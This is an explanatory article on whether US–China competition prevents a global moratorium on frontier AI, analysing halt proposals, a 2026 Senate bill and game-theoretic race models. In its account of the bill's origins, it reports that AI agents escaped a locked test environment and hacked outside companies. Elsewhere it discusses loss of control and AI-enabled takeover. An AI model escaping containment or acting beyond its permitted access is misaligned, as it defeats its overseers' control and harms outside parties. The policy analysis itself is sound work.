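# Competition between the United States and China as an obstacle to a global moratorium on AI development

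## Proposals to halt frontier AI, and the objection from rivalry

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies do most of this work, and the leading ones are American or Chinese. Since 2023, scientists, employees of these companies and some members of Congress have proposed slowing or stopping it because they fear it will produce systems nobody can control. A common reply is that the United States and China are rivals, that neither will stop while the other continues, and that a promise to stop would be worth little. Some of these claims could be true while others are false.

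### What a halt would stop

A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, which determine how it responds. Developers set these numbers through training, in which computers run the model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve the results. Training takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from a research institute that favours a halt, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) attribute progress to specialised chips used on a large scale and to better algorithms. Chips are easier to regulate than algorithms because they are expensive, few firms can make them, and frontier training needs thousands of them, whereas a better algorithm can be sent by email.

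Proposals for a halt tend to set their limits by training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. A bill that reached the House of Representatives in September 2026 treats a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training above 10²⁴. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so their limit would have covered it and the bill's would not. Any such limit has to change over time, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. The bill would have a new federal department adjust the threshold every year, and Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as training.

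A moratorium, or halt, is an agreed stop to the development of more capable frontier AI, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. People could keep using existing products. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," said Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the House bill, in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. His bill is a little stricter than that suggests. According to The Standard, companies could not modify or fine-tune the systems covered by the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released.

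Public debate often confuses a halt to new training with three other proposals. One is pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A country that paces itself still builds stronger models, but later than it could have. If it does so alone, its disadvantage depends on the length of the delay.

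Others would ban only superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Such a ban is meant to leave weaker AI alone, but whether it does depends largely on the definition. Sanders and Casar's summary of their September bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while Scripps News reports a definition that requires a system to exceed it. The first wording would also forbid AI that is only as good as people. Nobody knows in advance how much training would produce a dangerous system, so a ban meant to prevent one has to restrict training runs that might turn out to be harmless, and the more of them it restricts, the more it resembles a halt. OpenAI's leaders suggested something looser on 30 November 2026, a flexible limit on how much smarter than humans a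 superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That limit would allow some systems that a ban would forbid.

In American politics, the word "superintelligence" has recently also come to mean AI in general. President Donald Trump suggested to the United Nations in September 2026 that AI be renamed "super intelligence", and the broadcaster VOA now writes "SI" where others write "AI". When Trump calls the United States "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", he is therefore not claiming that anyone has built a machine that surpasses humanity.

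Finally, some proposals limit how people use AI without restricting its development. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have introduced legislation to restrict AI in fields such as medicine and banking, according to the magazine Responsible Statecraft. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, cited by VOA, said that Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Both governments could fully comply with such a rule while each trained the largest model it could afford. Their agreement on use is therefore weak evidence about whether they would agree to a halt.

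### From an open letter to a bill in Congress

The first proposal to attract wide attention was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model in March 2023, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. No such pause followed, although Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within days, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak.

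The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gave two answers to the objection from rivalry. It said that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system that may be uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. The second answer holds only if the pause is shorter than the lead, the time by which one country's best models are ahead of the other's. But the institute acknowledged that the safety rules and institutions the letter called for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so by its own account a pause short enough to protect the lead would be too short to finish that work.

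The Future of Life Institute's next large initiative, the Statement on Superintelligence, set no time limit. Released on 22 October 2025, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and some prominent Chinese figures. The institute reported almost 65,000 signatures that month, and the count had passed 134,000 by August 2026. Signatories described the proposal differently in the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; copy dated March 2026). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, declares that experts want to "ban" superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls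 the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The one-sentence statement names no country and no means of enforcement, so it leaves open what to do if one government accepts the prohibition and another does not.

The question reached government in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pressure grew in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade", and the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slower pace, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

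A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reprinted the text with 1,224 signatures. The letter warns that the automation of AI research may speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". It does not ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the request as one for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. That restraint presumably helped to collect signatures, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where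 Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, called the letter "softpedaling" because it speaks of "emerging risks" where he sees a serious prospect of extinction. By one count that thezvi quotes, the signatories made up only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, though they included many senior people.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version a day later. The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. On 22 November, after Meta's chief AI officer published an essay on the approach of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and could not wait until 2027. Sanders called for a pause the same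 day, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. By then the Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections. The Senate bill was still in committee when Sanders spoke for it again on 2 December, and he plans to reintroduce it in January, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026).

The bill's pause would begin in the United States alone and last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Neither condition depends on what China does. According to the Sanders and Casar summary, the bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. But American companies would have to stop whether or not those efforts had succeeded.

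### The objection in five premises

Competition with China is among the obstacles that the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) lists for the bill. The concern is common to both parties. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described the treatment of AI as a race between the two countries as bipartisan, with Sanders as the exception. Bessent has said that the "real threat to AI safety" would come from a global standard written by some country other than the United States, a remark that Responsible Statecraft reported. Such statements leave most of the reasoning unspoken. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

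1. Being first is worth a great deal to each government.
2. Whoever slows down alone loses the lead.
3. The rival will not agree to stop.
4. If the rival does sign an agreement, it will be tempted to run a secret programme: development that the agreement forbids, that the state backs or tolerates, and that it hides from the other parties.
5. That programme would not be found and answered in time.
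6. Therefore a moratorium is unattainable or unsafe.

Premises 1 and 2 concern a country that stops alone, so they count directly against a pause like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. They do not on their own count against a moratorium that both countries join, and people who want to slow down often accept them. "Pacing the Frontier" observes that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. (That act concerns data centres and is separate from the superintelligence bill.) Someone who shares Hassabis's view can accept both premises and still want an agreement with China.

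To reach the conclusion, the objector must add to the first two premises, and the "or" in line 6 allows two ways of doing so. The first is to add premise 3, which makes the moratorium unattainable because China will not sign. Premises 4 and 5 are then unnecessary. The second is to add premises 4 and 5, which make the moratorium unsafe if both governments sign, even if premise 3 is false. A defender of the moratorium who accepts the first two premises must therefore defeat premise 3 and at least one of premises 4 and 5.

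Some replies to the objection overlook this. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety startup, told Common Dreams that existential risk affects everyone and that "China is also concerned about this". If he is right, that is a reason to doubt premise 3 but not premise 4, since a government may sincerely fear a technology and still prefer to be the one that secretly has it. Willingness to negotiate is also good evidence against premise 3 but poor evidence against premise 4, because a government that intended to cheat would have a motive to sign promptly.

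The three claims need different kinds of evidence. Premise 3 depends on what officials have said and done, and on what terms, because a government that rejects a halt binding only itself may accept one that binds both sides. Premise 4 depends on what a government would gain by cheating and on how states have behaved under earlier treaties. The premise is only that the rival would be tempted to cheat, which is weaker than a prediction that it will. Premise 5 is largely a technical question about chips, electricity, inspectors and timing. It holds if nobody finds the programme soon enough, or if someone finds it but no response comes before the gain is irreversible.

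The premises affect one another through verification, the means by which parties check that the others keep an agreement. Good verification would weaken premise 4 as well as premise 5, because a government that expects to be caught and stopped has less reason to cheat. Poor verification could make premise 3 true, because a government that cannot check on its rival has a good reason not to sign. Today's refusals may therefore reflect the state of inspection technology as much as a settled wish to race. Scher and colleagues build their draft around this possibility, and expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret projects.

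Either country could be "the rival" in this argument. In Washington the word usually means China, but a Chinese official could equally ask whether the United States would agree to stop, whether it would hide a programme after signing, and whether China could find that programme in time. On the first question, the official could cite Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. An agreement has to satisfy both governments, so evidence about China alone can settle at most half of each of premises 3, 4 and 5.

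## Why each government may prefer to race

Two governments can agree that a mutual halt would be better for each of them than a race, and still race. Whether they do depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes and what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes several situations that people often group together as an "AI race".

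### Temptation and fear

If the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, each government would most like to race while its rival halts. Its second choice is for both to halt, its third is for both to race, and its last is to halt alone. Each government therefore does better by racing whatever it expects its rival to do, either to win if the rival halts or to avoid falling behind if the rival races. When both governments reason this way, both race, even though each would prefer that both halt.

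In an assurance game, each government would rather halt together than race alone, so it prefers restraint if, and only if, it expects restraint from the other side. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied to relations between states. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but he will leave his post if he suspects that another hunter is about to. The game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, because in either case neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. In the model of an AI pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), mutual racing remains stable even where a monitored pause could hold.

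According to Jervis, states in a prisoner's dilemma have offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect, while states in a stag hunt defect only out of fear. The difference matters for a moratorium. If Washington obtained proof that China had stopped training frontier models, it would have a reason to stop too in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would see an opportunity to gain an advantage.

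The security dilemma is one explanation for this fear. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, whatever its intentions. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, a threat Germany could not ignore. Similarly, a model that finds weaknesses in a country's own computer networks could also find them in a rival's. Two governments with purely defensive aims can therefore frighten each other into a race. Reassurances about current intentions can only partly calm these fears because, as Jervis notes, leaders cannot bind their successors.

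Jervis also reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three cases: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. It favoured building, but it left out the case in which neither country built. Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. The argument that America must race because China would otherwise lead likewise leaves out the case in which neither country races.

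If the same two players expect to repeat a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, defection is no longer the only rational choice, and Jervis treats the game much like a stag hunt. Repetition helps with tariffs or fishing quotas, but it helps less with superintelligence if the first country to build it could end the contest, because the loser could not retaliate in a later round.

### A worked example

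The payoffs below are invented. They show how the game between the two governments can change depending on how dangerous they think the technology is.

Let q be the chance of a catastrophe if only one government races, and p the chance if both do. Assume p is larger than q, since competitors have less time for precautions. A catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone, including a government that halted. If both halt, each gets 60. A government that races alone gets 100 if there is no catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 100(1−q). The government that halted has an expected payoff of 10(1−q). If both race, each has an expected payoff of 55(1−p).

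| Expected payoff to a government | q = 0.1, p = 0.2 | q = 0.5, p = 0.6 | q = 0.5, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| It halts alone | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | 44 | 22 | 2.75 |

With q = 0.1 and p = 0.2, each government does better by racing, whether its rival halts (90 to 60) or races (44 to 9). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments race even though they know that the race doubles the danger.

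When q exceeds 0.4, the payoff from racing alone, 100(1−q), falls below the 60 from a joint halt, so a government does best to halt if its rival halts. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the two governments are in an assurance game, in which each prefers a joint halt to racing alone (60 to 50) but does better by racing if its rival races (22 to 5).

With q = 0.5 and p = 0.95, joining a race yields 2.75 and staying out yields 5, so halting is best whatever the rival does. A government that believed these numbers would halt even without a treaty. But this requires a very pessimistic estimate, since when q is 0.5, p must exceed about 0.91 for halting alone to be better than racing.

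In the assurance game, whether halting is worth more to a government than racing depends on t, the probability it assigns to its rival halting. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.6, halting is worth 60t + 5(1−t) and racing is worth 50t + 22(1−t), so halting is worth more only if t is above 17/27, or about 63%. Each government needs less confidence in the other if a mutual race looks worse. If p rises to 0.9 and q stays at 0.5, the threshold falls to about 5%.

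The analysis so far has assumed that both governments hold the same beliefs, but they may not. Suppose a worried government believes q = 0.5 and p = 0.6, while an unworried one believes q = 0.1 and p = 0.2. The unworried government races whatever its rival does. The worried government can foresee this, and its best reply is to race too, even though it believes the result has a 60% chance of being catastrophic. If it instead believed that p was 0.95, it would stay out, and the unworried government would race alone. In either case, one unworried government is enough to prevent a halt, so raising concern about AI only in Washington or only in Beijing would not secure one.

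The difficulty grows with more than two developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the "unilateralist's curse" to AI, meaning that the least cautious actor determines the outcome for all. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could have afforded frontier training, so far fewer than 72 matter for a moratorium.

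*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a more elaborate model. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In the model, a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. If states see little harm in losing control of AI and are nearly equal in capability, a race is the only stable outcome. If they see more harm, they enter an assurance game, and if they see still more, both pause. When winning brings a smaller advantage, pausing becomes attractive at a lower level of perceived harm. The model also produces a lopsided case, in which the leading country pauses for fear of catastrophe while the one behind races to overtake it. The leader pauses partly because it still has a high probability of winning, so its "pause" looks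 more like extremely careful development than a full stop, which limits how far this case applies to a moratorium.

Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on perceived risk and argue that it is rising. Much of their evidence comes from researchers' open letters and from opinion polls, such as a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Neither the letters nor the polls show what decision-makers in Washington and Beijing think q is.

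### Racing more or less carefully

The worked example allows only two choices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead assume that every team races, and model how much safety each one chooses. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions do not affect that risk.

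A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ represents how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is large, a team gains little by skimping, because differences in capability usually decide the race.

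Risk falls when skill matters more and when enmity is lower. Surprisingly, more information can increase risk. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas in the report give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know both capabilities.

Which teams have reason to cut corners depends on whether they know each other's capabilities. When a team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its competitor is also weak. When every team's capability is public, any close race is dangerous, even one between two strong teams, because a small sacrifice of safety could decide it. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". There are exceptions, such as when e and μ are both 0.5, where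 the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

No team in the model can halt, and even a team that chooses complete safety keeps building. The model therefore does not support the conclusion that the United States and China should know less about each other, or that inspections are a bad idea. Its teams learn how capable their competitors are, whereas a party to a moratorium would want to know whether the other had stopped. The two are hard to separate in practice, since an inspector who checks a data centre may also learn how capable its owner is. Armstrong and colleagues also mention that secrecy can interfere with the trust an agreement would need.

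Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins, because luck in research sometimes lets a weaker team win. Each state's score, k, is its capability minus its safety, and state 1 wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time at m = 1 and 95% of the time at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

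This change confines the curse of information to highly decisive races. When a small lead almost guarantees victory and the rivals are hostile, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners improves a state's chances less, and public knowledge lowers the risk because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the effect of public knowledge reverses at m = 6. They also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, which seems closer to the American and Chinese situation, since either country's developers could lose control of a system. This increases the danger because each state controls only part of the overall risk, gains less from its own caution, and so takes less care.

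Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to show how much harm a mistaken estimate can do. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a race that private information made more dangerous. The case fits their model, but they chose it as an illustration, and they acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to quantify. Their plain-language post about the model, *Information in risky technology races*, warns against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

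All of these models assume that players calculate, whereas the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' appetite for risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices, which also depended on the opponent's actions, how the early rounds had gone and the fear of falling behind. Participants in an experiment are a poor stand-in for governments, and the risk fell only on the person who took it, so the result provides little evidence of how people treat a danger they impose on everyone. It does suggest that better information about the hazards of AI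 would not by itself remove the pressure to race.

### Whether a lead would become dominance

In the worked example, the lone racer got 100 and the country that halted got 10. That gap represents premise 1 of the objection, that being first is worth a great deal. The strongest argument for so large a gap is that the winner could dominate the loser. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for this, a "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to allow "complete world domination". The paper discusses it in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.

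A country that led in AI could become dominant by building AGI, which could do most or all of the work that people now do. Large numbers of these systems, working together, would speed up science and industry, and the country would turn its economic and technological superiority into military superiority. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors, could widen the lead along the way. A country a few months ahead when this process began might soon be several generations of models ahead.

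In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for AI to give the United States or China dominance over a nuclear power. The military gain must come very quickly or in a sudden jump, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual one. It must also undermine nuclear deterrence, since neither government could dominate a country still able to destroy its cities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might undermine deterrence. Better intelligence could reveal the positions of missiles and submarines, and fast autonomous weapons could disable command systems before anyone gave the order to retaliate.

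There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would have these effects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country with very advanced AI might dominate one with today's AI, but not one whose AI is only slightly less advanced. They also cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries are unlikely to convert AI advances into military dominance quickly. Military strength depends largely on having many weapons, such as drones, which have to be manufactured. Economic dominance may take even longer. Katzke and Futerman note that a state might gain its advantage from AGI by spreading it through the economy, even if it did not lead the technology's development.

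A lead is also hard to keep. A follower can learn from the leader's published models, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judge that AI companies cannot yet prevent a determined state from stealing their trained models. If theft failed, the rival could turn to sabotage or bomb a data centre. These possibilities make dominance less likely, but they create other dangers. Theft keeps the race close, and teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take the greatest risks when the race is close. An attack on a data centre could start a war.

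Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider these arguments conclusive, mainly because recursive self-improvement could give one side a large lead before its rival had time to respond. But they argue that such rapid progress also makes humans more likely to lose control of AI, in which case nobody has the advantage. This risk reduces the value of winning but does not show that winning is impossible.

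Doubt about dominance affects the choice to race in much the same way as fear of catastrophe. If the lone racer's payoff in the worked example is 70 instead of 100, halting becomes the best reply to a halt once q exceeds about 14%, rather than 40%. As with catastrophe, though, the choice depends on what governments believe. Jervis recalls the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how bad it would be to come second. Opponents thought the United States strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". American officials who now speak of winning the AI race, including in the title of the government's AI Action Plan, seem to share the supporters' view.

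### Whether racing defeats itself

The two main assumptions behind the case for racing are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both, but argue that anyone who believes them should be afraid to race.

If a country's rival is about to gain the power to dominate it, attacking the rival's project may be safer than waiting. Katzke and Futerman think an adversary might judge that it could keep such an attack limited, using cyber operations or conventional weapons. They see three ways the United States could avoid being attacked. Its adversaries might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. It might hide its progress, though this is unlikely for a project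 of that size. Or China might think its own chances of winning are too good to risk a war, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. They add that in one war game on this subject, the countries that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

An AI system that could defeat every army on earth, and so give its makers a decisive advantage, would also threaten their existence if they lost control of it. A country would gain such an advantage only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave the least time to develop methods of control. Whoever ran the system would also have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as the state had over other countries. Katzke and Futerman present this as a danger to American democracy. China's leaders do not depend on elections, but they too would have reason to fear a small group in their own country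 with that much power.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the two governments are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They assign each government a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, which is why they say that verification could be far from perfect. In the worked example, however, the chance had to be more than 63%. Verification therefore has to be better or worse depending on how bad each government thinks racing is, and supporters of racing would dispute how bad Katzke and Futerman assume it to be.

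Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 4, a mutual race at 2 and restraint alone at 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers. One danger is that a faster race leaves less time for safety work at every stage. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers can use each generation of AI for only half as long before the next replaces it. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because of their doubts about dominance, and say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy.

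That is true only in a strict sense. If the rival holds back, a government now gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. On these numbers, racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a government with the slightest doubt about its rival would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact figures, and note that extinction might be far worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen the case against racing. They also look to agreements with enforcement strong enough to deter defection. Their case against racing therefore depends a good deal on whether such agreements are possible.

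The best reply to both papers is that the rival may race anyway. In that case most of the danger already exists, and joining in adds a little to it while greatly reducing the chance of living under the rival's domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a government should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what, but they deny that any government can be certain of this. They argue that a country which races persuades its opponent to do the same, so believing in a race can cause one. They wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, partly because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems. They are right about a rival whose choice depends on what the other side does, but an unworried government, like the one in the worked example that puts q at 0.1, would race in any case.

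Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival would then go ahead, even though it knows that it is risking human extinction. Katzke and Futerman answer that both countries would still prefer that neither built superintelligence, and that an agreement could achieve this. On their figures, the agreement would have to reduce the chance of China developing it from 20% to below 10% before the United States did better by stopping. The chance would have to be lower still if the US government also valued winning for its own sake. China's leaders would need a similar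 assurance about the United States.

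## The American lead and the cost of slowing down alone

Premise 2 of the objection is that whoever slows down alone loses the lead. Chinese models are behind American ones on general capability tests, so in practice the premise is about the United States losing its lead. A country several months ahead can stop for a week and stay ahead. The dispute is over how long the United States could stop, or how much it could slow down, before China overtook it.

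### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the lead measure how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is today. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. Finke (2026) uses that figure in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* as the likely gap between the two countries if they signed an agreement.

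Newer estimates are similar. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (3 December 2026) puts China 6 to 7 months behind. The head of Anthropic wrote on 30 November that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, but only for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

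Epoch also tracks how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. This lag differs from China's lag behind the United States. Chinese companies publish many of their best models with open weights, but the open-weight group also includes American models and leaves out closed Chinese ones.

An average lag of seven months could be growing or shrinking. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, China has continuously narrowed the gap. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up. Both could be right, since a country can gain ground while still behind. Public tests also miss models that companies have not released. If American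 labs held a model back for six months, the measured lag would shrink even though their real lead had not.

The American advantage in compute looks larger than the advantage in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 blog essay, put American compute at ten times China's and equated this with a lead of one to two years. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China* reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei, Nvidia's biggest Chinese competitor, will have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Huawei comparison exaggerates the difference between the countries, because Chinese companies use Nvidia chips too.

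Chinese developers make up part of the difference by following American labs. They can train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work, or buy the same specialised training material later and more cheaply. They also learn from researchers' blog posts and from secrets stolen by spies. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow, which fits Astral Codex Ten's range. On that estimate, following saves China about seven months, and China would lose much of that help if American labs stopped advancing.

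### What happens when the leader stops

How long a leader could stop is the subject of the first proposition in Gan's paper. Gan divides the follower's progress into two parts. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from the leader, closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. When the leader stops, the gap G therefore shrinks by a + δG a month, and the follower catches up after

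T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a),

where G₀ is the gap on the day the leader stops.

Suppose that the leader and the follower each gain 1 unit of capability a month and that the follower is 6 units, or six months, behind. Suppose also that 0.8 of the follower's monthly unit comes from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research, which makes δ about 13%. If the leader stops, the follower at first continues at its old speed, then slows as it has less left to learn from the leader. When it is 3 units behind, diffusion brings 0.4 units a month and its total speed is 0.6. Just before it catches up, its speed is down to about 0.2. It closes the first half of the gap in just under four months but needs more than eight for the second half, or about 12 in all. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would have needed only six.

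Gan's full calibration adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research. In it, the follower starts six months behind, needs 12 months to catch up, and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. These figures are illustrative. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that offered them as judgments in a worked example, and then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. Because the 81% was derived from the 12-month figure, it cannot be evidence for that figure.

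The result is sensitive to that share. In the simpler version, a follower that is six months behind and gets half of its progress from diffusion catches up in 8.3 months instead of 12. ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that following matters a good deal, but it is an estimate of how far behind China would be without following, not of how much following contributes to China's current speed. The smooth curve also leaves out theft, although a stolen frontier model could close much of the gap in a day. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing trained models from American companies.

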